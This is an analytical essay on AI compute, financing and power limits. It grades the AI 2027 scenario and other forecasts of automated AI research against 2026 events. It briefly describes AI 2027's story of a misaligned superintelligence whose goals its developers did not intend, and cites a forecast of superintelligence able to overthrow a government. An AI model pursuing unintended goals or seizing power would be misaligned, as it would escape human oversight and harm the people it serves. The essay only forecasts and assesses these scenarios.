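Developers divide their compute between pretraining, reinforcement learning and running models (inference). In pretraining, the text already exists, so the chips can process long stretches of it at once. Reinforcement learning is more like inference, because the model has to write its attempts before a program can score them.

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) explains why language models generate text slowly. Chips process a user's whole input in parallel, which keeps their arithmetic units busy. They then generate the output one token at a time, and each step requires moving the model's parameters out of memory again. For Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model with a trillion parameters, that means about 500 gigabytes per step. One step can serve hundreds of users at once, but memory speed still tends to limit how fast the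 chips generate text.

Agents need especially long inputs because they carry a record of their work so far. Epoch AI estimated that the latest-generation Nvidia chips sold by the end of 2025 could together generate 20 billion tokens a second running Kimi K2.6 with inputs of 8,000 tokens, but only 500 million with inputs of 128,000 tokens. Total memory speed has been growing faster than total arithmetic speed, which helps explain why the capacity to run agents grew 4.6 times in a year while raw compute grew 2.6 times. Reinforcement learning for agents consists largely of running them, so it should benefit from this growth too.

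Customers and researchers compete for these chips. In May, Epoch AI estimated that demand for tokens was growing roughly tenfold a year and the capacity to produce them 3.4-fold, though it had only rough proxies for demand. Tech Brew's *The great compute crunch* (2026) reported in April that OpenAI had dropped its video model, Sora, partly to free up compute, and that Anthropic was metering use at peak hours. When demand grows faster than capacity, a laboratory can own far more chips than a year earlier and still have little to spare for training.

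### The largest training runs

xAI trained Grok 4 with about 5 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, the largest training run that Epoch AI knows of. Grok 4 came out in July 2025, and developers have disclosed little about their training runs since, so the true record is probably much higher. Colossus 2, a data center in Memphis, Tennessee, has the computing power of 1.5 million H100s. If its chips ran at 40% of their top speed, it could repeat Grok 4's training in about five days, or finish a run 20 times larger in 100 days.

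The size of a training run is also a poor guide to how good the model is. *Power & grid demand*, a page that republishes Epoch AI's data, lists about 4 × 10²⁶ operations for GPT-4.5 and 6 × 10²⁵ for GPT-5. GPT-5 is the stronger model, though it used less than a sixth of the compute.

Algorithmic efficiency measures how much less compute a developer needs to reach the same ability as before. If training compute grows fivefold in a year, the combined effect is like having 15 times the compute if efficiency improves threefold, and 50 times if it improves tenfold. Uncertainty about efficiency gains affects a forecast more than any plausible error in the count of chips.

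Efficiency gains also depend partly on compute. Aigazine reports that as compute increases, most of these gains come from changes that help more in larger runs. One example is the switch to the transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. A developer that stopped adding compute would therefore also miss some of the gains in efficiency.

Models are also quickly becoming more efficient to run. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, depending on the level. That range is too wide for forecasting, but even a ninefold yearly fall is far more than better chips can explain.

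### Whether reinforcement learning gave a temporary boost

Early in 2026, some forecasters expected the rapid progress since 2024 to fade once reinforcement learning took up a large share of training compute. Suppose total training compute grows fivefold a year, and the share for reinforcement learning rises from 1% to 10%, then 50%, then 60%. Compute for reinforcement learning then grows 50-fold in the first year, 25-fold in the second, but only sixfold in the third.

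If this argument is right, growth in METR's time horizons would slow during 2026, from doubling roughly every 3.5 months to doubling every seven months again by 2027. The gains already made would remain. Two years at the faster rate leave horizons about ten times longer than two years at the slower rate.

No slowdown had appeared by November, when METR's doubling time was 3.6 months. Epoch AI's dashboard still showed the best score on its capabilities index rising in a straight line at 14 points a year. If the boost from reasoning had been fading, recent growth should have slowed toward 6 points a year, the rate for models without reasoning. Instead, the autumn's best models scored above the line.

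The arithmetic behind the argument is still correct, since reinforcement learning's share of compute can't keep multiplying. But laboratories don't publish how much compute they give it, and the share may have been further from its limit than the forecasters assumed. Other improvements may also have hidden the fade. OpenAI apparently fixed its pretraining in 2026, and AI was helping with research at Anthropic.

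The prediction for 2027 could still come true, but the limit on reinforcement learning is no longer enough reason by itself to expect a slowdown. Laboratories found a second source of rapid gains before the first clearly ran out, and they might find another.

### Power and factories

Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks Amazon's site in New Carlisle, Indiana, built for Anthropic, first, with about 1,037 megawatts for its computing equipment. Colossus 2, which led in September, is second with about 946 megawatts. For comparison, the city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average. One in five of the estimates is off by a factor of more than 1.4, so the order of the two sites is uncertain. Colossus 2 has much more computing power because New Carlisle's Amazon chips do less computation per watt.

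Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) found in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* that the power needs of the leading systems had doubled every year since 2019. The record for power at a single site has since grown 2.3-fold a year, doubling every ten months. Chips become about 40% more energy-efficient each year. Multiplying the two rates gives 3.2-fold growth in computing power a year, close to the seven-month doubling that Epoch AI observes at the largest sites.

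Construction plans suggest that power capacity at the largest AI site will grow more slowly. The largest site that Epoch AI tracks, Microsoft's Fairwater in Wisconsin, should reach 2,263 megawatts in the second quarter of 2028. If it is the largest in the world then, the record will have grown from New Carlisle's current capacity with a doubling time of about 16 months. A gigawatt site takes around two years to build, so there is little time for an unannounced site to overtake Fairwater, though owners could still expand sites already under construction. Developers can also use several sites, so this limits the size of the largest site more than total compute.

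Factories may be a tighter limit than power. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) reports that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes nearly all leading AI chips. Three companies make most of the high-bandwidth memory those chips use, which was perhaps the tightest constraint in late 2025. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that etch the finest patterns. All these companies have to expand together to increase chip production, and that takes more than a few months no matter how much a customer spends.

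### Whether the money will last

Nvidia's sales are the best evidence that spending is still growing. *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (Xinhua, 2026) reports quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, double that of a year earlier. Data centers brought in $108 billion of that, or about 93%, which is nearly as much as the $115.3 billion of data center revenue Epoch AI records for the entire fiscal year that ended in January 2025.

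The revenue of the laboratories that use these chips is less reassuring. OpenAI's annualized revenue had passed $25 billion by February and was about $50 billion at the end of November. But Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026) reports that the figure had barely changed in two months, while OpenAI says it is "rapidly growing." The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026) reports that OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter and had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion. The company was spending about two dollars for every dollar it earned, so its growth depends on investors.

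Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) argues that money is unlikely to run short first. Anthropic announced a $50 billion building plan in November 2025, when its annualized revenue was under $9 billion, and lenders have since committed nearly that much. Of this, $34.5 billion is for chips that Anthropic will lease for five years. Broadcom, which profits from the chips, guarantees $30 billion of that debt. Lenders accepted 5.75% interest on most of the guaranteed part and wanted 8.5% on the rest, which would be repaid last in a default. Forkast's *Anthropic SPVs stack $71 billion in chip lease debt in 60 days* gives a larger total for Anthropic's recent borrowing.

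The Information disagrees, calling capital the main bottleneck in its introduction to a panel of cloud company executives. It cites Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang's estimate that a gigawatt of capacity can cost as much as $50 billion. Both views could be right, because a smaller company without a backer like Broadcom will find it harder to borrow.

Guarantees like Broadcom's also spread the risk. If Anthropic stopped paying, Broadcom would lose a major customer and could owe lenders up to $29 billion at the same time. In late November, the Bank of England called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warned that stress in one area could spread to others (Reuters, *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*, 2026). The largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds in 2026. In June, Epoch AI projected that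 capital spending at five of these companies would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter (*AI data centers*).

Shareholders have already become more cautious. An index of chip stocks lost a quarter of its value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (2026). Lower share prices don't cancel any orders, but they make raising money more expensive, which hurts unprofitable companies most.

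The economist Jason Furman (2026) estimates in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* that building data centers has raised US GDP by about 0.3%, or 0.6% with the accompanying stock market boom. Epoch AI estimates that spending on AI data centers, hardware and networking was much larger, at 1.4% of GDP in early 2026. The effect on GDP is smaller mainly because most of the money buys imports, which count toward other countries' output. Furman calls the signs of productivity gains from AI "debatable and not large." Productivity gains matter more to a forecast than the 0.3%, because customers will keep paying enough to cover this debt only if AI makes them more productive.

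### How long a spending slowdown would take to reach models

Even if spending stopped growing, the world's stock of compute would continue to grow. The table shows how many times larger the stock would become in each year, assuming that the compute added annually had been growing 2.5-fold a year before spending levelled off, that chips stay in use, and that performance per dollar keeps improving by 49% a year.

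| Spending | First year | Second year | Third year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps rising 68% a year | 2.50 | 2.50 | 2.50 |
| Stays flat | 1.89 | 1.70 | 1.62 |
| Halves, then stays flat | 1.45 | 1.46 | 1.47 |

The effect on models would come even later. Anthropic's lenders release the money for its chips in about 16 stages over just over a year, so equipment financed in 2026 will still be arriving in summer 2027. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) assumes that chips are in use one and a half to six months after Nvidia records the sale. Training and testing a model might take another three to six months.

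Suppose buyers stopped increasing their orders in January 2027, with 6 to 12 months of deliveries already arranged. The delays add up to 10.5 months at the shortest and 24 at the longest, so the first models trained with less compute than the old trend implies would appear between late 2027 and the start of 2029. In *Are we dismissing AI spend before the 6x lands?*, Alderson finds a similar lag in the past, estimating that developers trained the leading models of late 2025 on chips installed by 2024.

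A financial panic could have a faster effect. Buyers might cancel orders, and a laboratory short of cash could move chips from research to paying customers within weeks or months. Without a panic, the autumn's fall in share prices is little reason to expect weaker models in 2027, but it makes forecasts for 2028 and 2029 less certain.

### Slowing down on purpose

Leaders of AI laboratories have also proposed limiting the pace of AI development. In July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. In November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed outside testing, government power to block risky training, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one, in *We Must Pace the Frontier,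 Part 2* (2026). OpenAI's leaders have proposed shared limits on capability, possibly measured by perplexity.

If a laboratory produced a much stronger model every six months, a wait of two or three months each time would stretch the cycle to eight or nine months and slow progress by a quarter to a third. The real effect would probably be smaller, because researchers could keep working with the previous model and new chips would keep arriving. A laboratory whose compute quadruples every year has 26% more compute after 60 days and 41% more after 90, so it could make up some of the lost time afterward.

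A wait like this would slow progress at once, whereas a spending cut would take a year or two to have an effect. But the wait would work only if rivals agreed to it or were too far behind to exploit it. Chinese developers have much less hardware. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2. Yet the best open-weight model trailed the leading proprietary ones by only 93 days in December, so a 90-day wait could eliminate nearly the whole lead.

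Legislation is unlikely to have much effect on the models of 2027. The new Congress doesn't meet until January, any bill would need President Trump's signature, and Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that his adviser David Sacks called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture." Voluntary pauses like OpenAI's in September are more likely to matter next year.

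## AI 2027 and other forecasts checked against events

Most predictions about AI are too vague to check afterward. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) tried to avoid this by filling *AI 2027*, a story published on April 3, with dates and numbers. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, runs the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the story. The group has since graded its own predictions and revised its forecasts several times, which makes its record unusually easy to examine.

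### What the scenario predicted

*AI 2027* follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company in a race with China. By mid-2027, AI agents take over most of OpenBrain's research and make its progress ten times as fast. They help build Agent-4, a superhuman AI researcher. By the end of the year, the result is a misaligned superintelligence, a system far more capable than people, with goals its developers didn't intend. The story has two endings, one in which the developers slow down and one in which they race on.

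The authors chose 2027 because it was the most likely single year, but their median forecasts were later. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* gives Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion as 2028 and puts the other authors' in the late 2020s or early 2030s. It suggests treating the story as an 80th-percentile fast scenario, meaning events had about a one-in-five chance of moving at least that quickly. So an uneventful 2027 would contradict the story but would not show that the authors' probabilities were wrong.

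### Grading the first year

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) measures how fast events moved compared with the scenario. For example, OpenAI was worth $300 billion when the scenario came out. In the scenario, the leading company reaches $500 billion in June 2025, about two months later. OpenAI reached it in October, after about six months, which is roughly a third of the predicted pace.

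| Measure | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualized revenue, 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| $500 billion valuation | June 2025 | October 2025 |

AI 2027's numerical predictions came true at about 65% of the predicted pace, averaged across categories. Most of its qualitative predictions were on schedule, including the prediction that the personal-assistant agents of 2025 would be impressive in demonstrations but struggle to find users. A note added in July raised the figure for the numerical predictions to about 75% after more data came in.

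These percentages depend so heavily on the method of averaging that the difference between 65% and 75% is small by comparison. In the February data, treating each prediction separately instead of grouping them into categories gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, though Lifland and Kokotajlo considered this a worse indicator. By August, the AI Futures Project was giving a range of 70% to 90%.

The time horizon prediction is harder to grade because AI 2027's 2025 graph contained an error. Its curve rose faster than a central run of the scenario's own forecasting model. METR's 80% horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of the central run but only 0.66 times the pace of the published curve. The model did well on this measure, but readers in 2025 saw the graph, so it's fair to grade the scenario's public claim by the lower figure.

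The newsletter Second Thoughts objects that the 65% mostly reflects benchmark scores and data center construction, and that the speed-up AI gives to research was only 17% of what the scenario had predicted. The objection is strong because the rest of the scenario depends on that speed-up. One of the scenario's authors replied that the laboratories' revenue had since overtaken the prediction, and revenue is at least evidence that customers find the models useful. The research figure is low because the authors had lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping in early 2025, so the actual speed-up started further behind the scenario than they'd thought.

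AI 2027's political predictions have been less accurate than its technical ones. In "China Wakes Up", a chapter set in mid-2026, the Chinese government consolidates the country's AI projects and prioritizes acquiring chips. The AI Futures Project concedes that this doesn't seem to have happened. AI 2027 did predict the gap between Chinese and American models well. It predicted a gap of about six months, and the gap on the Epoch Capabilities Index is seven.

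A slower pace would only delay the scenario's ending. The scenario has AI going from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027. At 65% of that pace, the transition would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected growth in compute and staff to slow, so they moved the transition to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

### The milestones and the moving dates

The group's forecasts use four milestones, which are easy to confuse.

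| Milestone | Definition |
|---|---|
| Automated Coder | An AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | A company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than have the world's best human researchers without AI |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI | AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
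| Superintelligence | AI is much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks |

An Automated Coder could still need people to choose its projects, and a Superhuman AI Researcher could be a poor lawyer.

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 31, 2025) put full coding automation three to five years later than the group's earlier model, largely because the new model assumed that AI would speed up research less before fully automating coding. The forecasts moved earlier during 2026. The table gives median dates for the Automated Coder from Kokotajlo and his colleague Eli Lifland.

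| Forecast made in | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) attributes April's change mainly to METR's new task suite and strong results from new models. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He also cut the 80% time horizon he assumed an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him. At one doubling every four months, the lower requirement alone brings the date forward by about six months. No measurement establishes what the requirement should be, so this part of the change rests on his impression of one model.

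The medians changed little in August, but the ranges were very wide. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gives Kokotajlo's 10th and 90th percentiles as January 2027 and April 2030, and Lifland's as June 2027 and October 2070. The forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down.

Five days after METR published its assessment of Anthropic, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all expected a Superhuman AI Researcher at some point in 2027 and gave a 35% to 65% chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028. In August, even Kokotajlo, whose dates were the earliest, had given only a 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029. Lifland moved further than Kokotajlo. His August median for the Automated Coder, an easier milestone, was more than two years later than the date he now considers likely for a Superhuman AI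 Researcher.

### How the model works

The AI Futures Model simulates a feedback loop. AI does part of a laboratory's coding and research, which increases effective compute (training compute adjusted for better methods). More effective compute produces better AI, which does more of the work. In the simulation, AI automates coding first and then research taste, the skill of choosing which experiments to run. The model includes growth in chips and staff, and the forecasters run it many times with different values for everything they are unsure about.

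The most important unknown is how capable AI must be to count as an Automated Coder. The group estimates this in three ways: from time horizons, from laboratory revenue (which has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index), and from coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. Coding uplift is the group's favorite, and a simplified version needs only three numbers. If uplift is *u* and the part due to AI, *u* − 1, doubles every *d* months, the time until uplift reaches a target *U* is

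months = d × log₂((U − 1) / (u − 1))

In August, Kokotajlo put current uplift at 2, the doubling time at 5 months and the target at 20. Those inputs give a ratio of 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months, and puts the arrival of the Automated Coder in May 2028. The other rows each change one input.

| Input | Months from August 2026 | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's medians | 21 | May 2028 |
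| Current uplift of 4, as in an Anthropic staff survey | 13 | September 2027 |
| Current uplift of 1.04, his approximate lower bound | 44 | Spring 2030 |
| Doubling time of 3.6 months | 15 | November 2027 |

Even a very large disagreement about current uplift changes the forecast date by less than three years, because exponential growth soon makes up for a low starting value. The forecast depends more on the assumption that the doubling will continue.

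The evidence for the doubling time is weak. Anthropic's staff surveys put uplift at 1.25 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and at 4 for Claude Mythos Preview about seven months later, which implies a doubling time of two months. The group lengthened that estimate because Mythos Preview was unusually strong for its date. If employees always exaggerate AI's contribution by the same proportion, the exaggeration doesn't affect the doubling time. But the earlier figure is a median among heavy users of Claude Code and the later one is a geometric mean, so part of the rise could come from asking different people or summarizing their answers differently.

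The three ways of estimating the requirement gave similar dates, which the group found somewhat encouraging. The same few people chose the inputs for all three, however, which makes the agreement less encouraging. The group acknowledges that its members may have favored numbers that fit what they already believed, though they tried to choose the inputs before looking at the results.

The forecasters adjust the model's dates using their own judgment. In August Lifland moved his later to allow for mistakes in the model and shortages of training data. Brendan Halstead thought a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 was too confident and cut it to 60%. In 2025, Lifland's median for a similar milestone was 2030, while the model behind *AI 2027* gave December 2028. He now thinks his own date was better.

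### Fitting the model to a surprise

METR's estimates imply that AI had sped up Anthropic's progress to about 1.7 times its historical rate. In August, the AI Futures Model had given less than a 4% chance of an acceleration that large by November, even with Kokotajlo's inputs. A speedup of that size would put Anthropic five months ahead of the *AI 2027* story. AI's contribution to research had been far behind the other measures in the August grading, so one outside assessment moved it from well behind schedule to ahead. That change reflects the difficulty of measuring AI's contribution as much as its growth.

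The group refitted the model by discarding every simulated history that didn't match METR's estimates. In the remaining runs, the median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027, three months after the forecast. When the group also required an acceleration of 1.2 in May 2026, the dates became later, because growing from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months is slower than the growth in most runs that match only the November figure.

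This procedure takes an uncertain estimate largely at face value. Suppose the model's 4% probability for a 1.7-fold acceleration was correct. Suppose also that METR would produce such an estimate 60% of the time if the acceleration were real, and 20% of the time if the true figure were much lower. Then the estimate raises the probability only from 4% to 11%. Anyone who becomes confident in the 1.7 figure must believe either that METR's evidence is much stronger than this or that the model's 4% was too low.

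A mistake in the model is quite likely. Filtering changes the model's inputs but not its structure, so if the structure is wrong, the surviving runs may also be wrong about what happens next. Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause, considering both different inputs and changes to the model, but reached no strong conclusion.

The surviving runs typically assume that AI's research taste already matched the median human researcher's in September 2026. Preliminary results from P-Zero Research give this some support. The AI Futures Project cites them as showing that Claude Opus 5 matched human experts on research-taste tasks with checkable answers. But METR and Anthropic both found serious weaknesses in judgment when answers were harder to check, and a laboratory's most important choices are mostly hard to check.

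### Simple extrapolations

Lifland and colleagues compared the refitted model with several cruder methods. All the dates below are for a Superhuman AI Researcher.

| Method | Date | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 | Assumes the recent fast pace lasts, and leaves out any further speed-up |
| Extend self-reported labor uplift exponentially | Mid-2028 | People overestimate their own uplift |
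| Extend Anthropic's automation index | Late 2027 | Claude rated much of its own contribution |
| Extend the growth in uplift per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 | The date depends on how much automation there was a year ago |
| Tom Davidson's toy model | Sometime in 2027 | Assumes that AI research can accelerate without more chips |

The agreement of so many methods on 2027 or 2028 is weaker evidence than it looks, because they share most of their data. Nearly all depend on recent data from Anthropic, so if its progress in 2026 was a temporary burst, most of their dates are too early. Several also leave out the effect of AI speeding up research further, which would make their dates too late. Which error is larger depends on the strength of this feedback loop, which the extrapolations don't measure.

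### Objections to 2027

In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) is less comfortable with METR's findings, which he had at first largely endorsed. One of his arguments concerns the compute that researchers use for experiments rather than for training the final model. METR said that faster growth in training compute did not explain Anthropic's acceleration, but it didn't rule out faster growth in experimental compute as an explanation. Tadepalli calculates that if experimental compute had grown at twice its usual rate, progress would have been 1.24 times as fast even with no extra help from AI. Some growth above trend seems likely, because a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more chips.

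Tadepalli also doubts that AI makes each researcher seven times as fast, a figure he had earlier used to explain the acceleration. By his calculation, a company with that speed-up should be willing to lose 98% of its researchers rather than its AI models. OpenAI's staff said they would give up 40% of their team, which he converts to a speed-up of only 1.3. Both conversions fit the rule that making everyone *s* times faster is worth about as much as having *s*² times as many people. Speed is worth more than numbers because a large team has to divide work and wait for results. With a speed-up of 1.3, AI would have raised the overall rate of progress by only 10% to 12%. Tadepalli expects the true effect to be only slightly larger.

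This casts more doubt on the Slack polls than on METR's central estimate, which came mainly from test scores. The OpenAI survey is also only indirect evidence about Anthropic.

It is a separate question whether automated AI research would lead to AI that outperforms experts at everything. As Tadepalli points out, METR's assessment does not cover this step, so someone who in October expected AI to stall there had no reason to change their mind in November. In *AI Takeoff*, ronbodkin (2026) tests how much this matters with a variant of the group's model that splits research taste into two skills. One is predicting whether an improvement found in a small experiment will hold up in a large one, which a laboratory can check. The other is judging whether the measured improvement is useful in practice, which is much harder to check and so harder to train.

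If both skills improve quickly, the variant gives Top-Expert-Dominating AI in June 2027, close to the date from the group's own model. If the skill that is hard to check improves at a sixth of that rate, the date becomes February 2029, 20 months later. No one has measured how fast that skill improves.

Naam also compares the scenario with OpenAI's and Google's internal records. At 80% success, the task lengths in *AI 2027* are 111 times OpenAI's and 114 times Google's. Yet *AI 2027*'s central model run matched METR's 80% horizon almost exactly through 2025. The two results are compatible because the forecast was about benchmark tasks and Naam compares it with real ones. But the scenario uses benchmark horizons to date the automation of real research, so a large and lasting gap between benchmark and real-task horizons would delay its later events.

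Mowshowitz is between the two sides and puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He thinks the forecasters moved in the right direction, but that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome instead of a serious possibility. His view seems to fit the evidence better. METR's report justified earlier dates, but one year's data from one company is a weak basis for a median in early 2027.

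### Other forecasters' records

On January 14, when the best measured 50% time horizon was about five hours, Ajeya Cotra published a median forecast of 24 hours for the end of 2026, with a 60% chance of a figure between 15 and 40 hours. Within weeks, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, and Cotra wrote in Planned Obsolescence that the forecast already felt much too conservative. Cotra's new guess was over 100 hours.

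METR's November chart put GPT-6 Astra's time horizon at about 40 hours. If the horizon kept doubling every 3.6 months from that model's release in September, it would reach roughly 80 hours by the end of December. That is more than three times Cotra's original median and a little below her revised guess, so she was right to revise upward but went slightly too far. METR changed its task suite during the year, so a more precise comparison would be meaningless.

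Cotra expected a jump because long software projects may be easier to divide than short tasks. An hour of debugging one fault is hard to split among several people, but a project of several months can usually be broken into pieces of a few weeks each. If so, agents that can reliably do 80-hour tasks could keep making progress on projects of almost any size, with some agents managing others. Cotra expected this to work only partly, since dividing up a six-month project precisely enough might take two months.

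Cotra also gave a 10% chance that AI would fully automate AI research and development during 2026. This hasn't happened, with less than a month left in the year. But a forecast of 1% or 20% would fit that outcome nearly as well, so judging such forecasts takes dozens of them.

The AI 2025 forecasting survey collected predictions for the end of 2025. Lifland and Kokotajlo report that respondents expected a top score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified, when the actual figure was 81%, and underestimated the AI companies' combined revenue by about half. *AI 2027* erred in the same directions, though its revenue prediction was much closer. A revenue forecast inferred from benchmark scores would have been even further off.

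Expectations of AI progress fell in 2025 before they rose in 2026. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) judged that full automation of AI research before 2028 would mostly require a breakthrough that broke existing trends. Progress that year had been less unusual than the essay's author had thought plausible. Forecasters now disagree about whether Anthropic's acceleration counts as such a break.

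Anthropic made one of the boldest official predictions. According to Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, the company told the US government in March 2025 that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. It defined this as AI that matches or exceeds Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. The prediction looks much better for mathematics than it did at the time, but it will probably fail across most disciplines because even the strongest models still make the errors of judgment that METR and Anthropic found in the autumn.

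### Whether AI research resembles mathematics

Early in 2026, Dwarkesh Patel would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030.

Patel argues mainly that AI research suits current models even better than mathematics does. Mathematicians want new concepts, and proving conjectures is only a means to them. AI laboratories mostly want whatever makes training cheaper or models smarter, whether or not anyone understands why it works. An agent that tries thousands of combinations of known ideas could therefore be worth more to a laboratory than to a mathematics department. Patel also cites a friend at an AI laboratory who thinks people could have invented the transformer two years earlier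 from ideas already in circulation.

Critics replied that improving a measurement is easy compared with deciding what to measure. *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) answers that good measures already exist, such as how well a model predicts unseen text or how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game. Patel also describes a study he helped fund, which found that better data explained more of the progress in pretraining since 2019 than better network designs did. The data improved mainly through filtering text and generating synthetic data, which machine-learning researchers do without expertise in other fields.

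Patel is persuasive about pretraining, where results are easy to measure, but less so about AI development as a whole. OpenAI's and Anthropic's dispute over perplexity shows that even a very good measure can miss much of what makes a model capable. Epoch AI asked agents to invent a training method, and even with a clear target they achieved only a small part of the gain that humans had made. The agents ran on models from the summer, however, and such a gap can close quickly, as it did in mathematics.

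### Why the dates range from 2027 to 2050

Forecasts of when AI will match experts range from next year to the middle of the century. The Forecasting Research Institute polled experts and superforecasters in April and May 2026 for *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The table lists their medians alongside forecasts from November.

| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
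| Median expert | AI beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if it happens this century |
| Median superforecaster | The same | 2047, if it happens this century |
| Ege Erdil, Google DeepMind | Full automation | Median of 2040 |
| Dwarkesh Patel | AI at least as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
| AI Futures Project authors | Top-Expert-Dominating AI | 35% to 65% before 2028 |
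| Paul Christiano, AI safety researcher | Superintelligence able to overthrow a government | One in three within a year |

Christiano's estimate, reported in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026), assumes that no one slows down, as does the AI Futures Project's.

The forecast dates differ partly because they refer to different milestones. The word "every" makes the institute's question demanding, because a single occupation can delay the date. Suppose there are 300 such occupations and AI has a 99% chance of having passed the standard in each by some year. If the chances were independent, the probability that it had passed in all of them would be only 5%. In reality the chances are correlated, so the effect is smaller, but a person could still expect AI to do nearly all office work by 2035 and answer 2050. "Full automation" may be harder still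 if it includes physical work.

The dates of the surveys also matter, because the institute's panel answered before Claude Fable 5 came out, before the autumn's mathematics results and before METR's assessment. Patel brought his forecast forward by several years within about three months of that autumn. A similar change would still leave the median expert's forecast in the mid-2040s, so timing can't explain most of the gap.

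The rest comes from views about bottlenecks. In a debate on November 27, Erdil gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029, and Kokotajlo gave more than 50% (Patel, 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*). This comparison isolates their views about bottlenecks unusually well because they were discussing the same event on the same day with access to much the same evidence.

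Erdil traces the difference to the "software-only singularity", the idea that AI could keep improving itself rapidly with a fixed supply of chips and real-world data. Each improvement in software makes AI better at finding the next one, but the easiest improvements are found first. If each gain leads to another 0.7 times as large, the gains shrink toward zero, and all the later ones together add only a little over twice the original. If each leads to another 1.1 times as large, progress accelerates until something else stops it. No one has measured this ratio well, and a modest disagreement about it can lead one forecaster to expect a decade of ordinary progress and another to expect extraordinary progress within a year.

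Medians make such disagreements look larger than they are. Two forecasters might agree that full automation will come in about 2028 if the feedback loop is strong and about 2045 if it is weak. If one gives the strong loop a 55% chance and the other 45%, their medians will be about 17 years apart, although they barely disagree. Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree by more than this, but they told Patel that the difference in their probabilities isn't huge and that either probability calls for serious preparation.

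People inside the industry also expect more than people outside it. Anthropic's *The AI expectations gap* (2026) reports that 91% of its responding staff expect AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults. Both groups answered in August and largely agreed about what AI could already do, so differences in timing or knowledge of current models explain little of the gap. Anthropic's employees have seen stronger models than the public has, and people who expect little from AI seldom apply to work there.

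### What a short-term record is worth

Short-term accuracy mostly tests whether a forecaster has identified current trends. *AI 2027* did this quite well, and the critics who dismissed it as science fiction in 2025 were wrong about how fast AI would improve. But its predictions for 2025 and early 2026 only required existing trends to continue. Its later prediction, that automated research will compress years of progress into months, depends on how much AI speeds up its own development. A forecaster who expected this feedback loop to be weak and superintelligence to arrive in 2045 could have made the same predictions for 2025 and been equally accurate.

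The 4% forecast is more informative because it concerned the acceleration itself. If METR's estimate holds up, the AI Futures Model underestimated that acceleration, which matters most for the model's later dates. That is a reason to take early dates more seriously, but also to trust the model less, even when it gives an early date.

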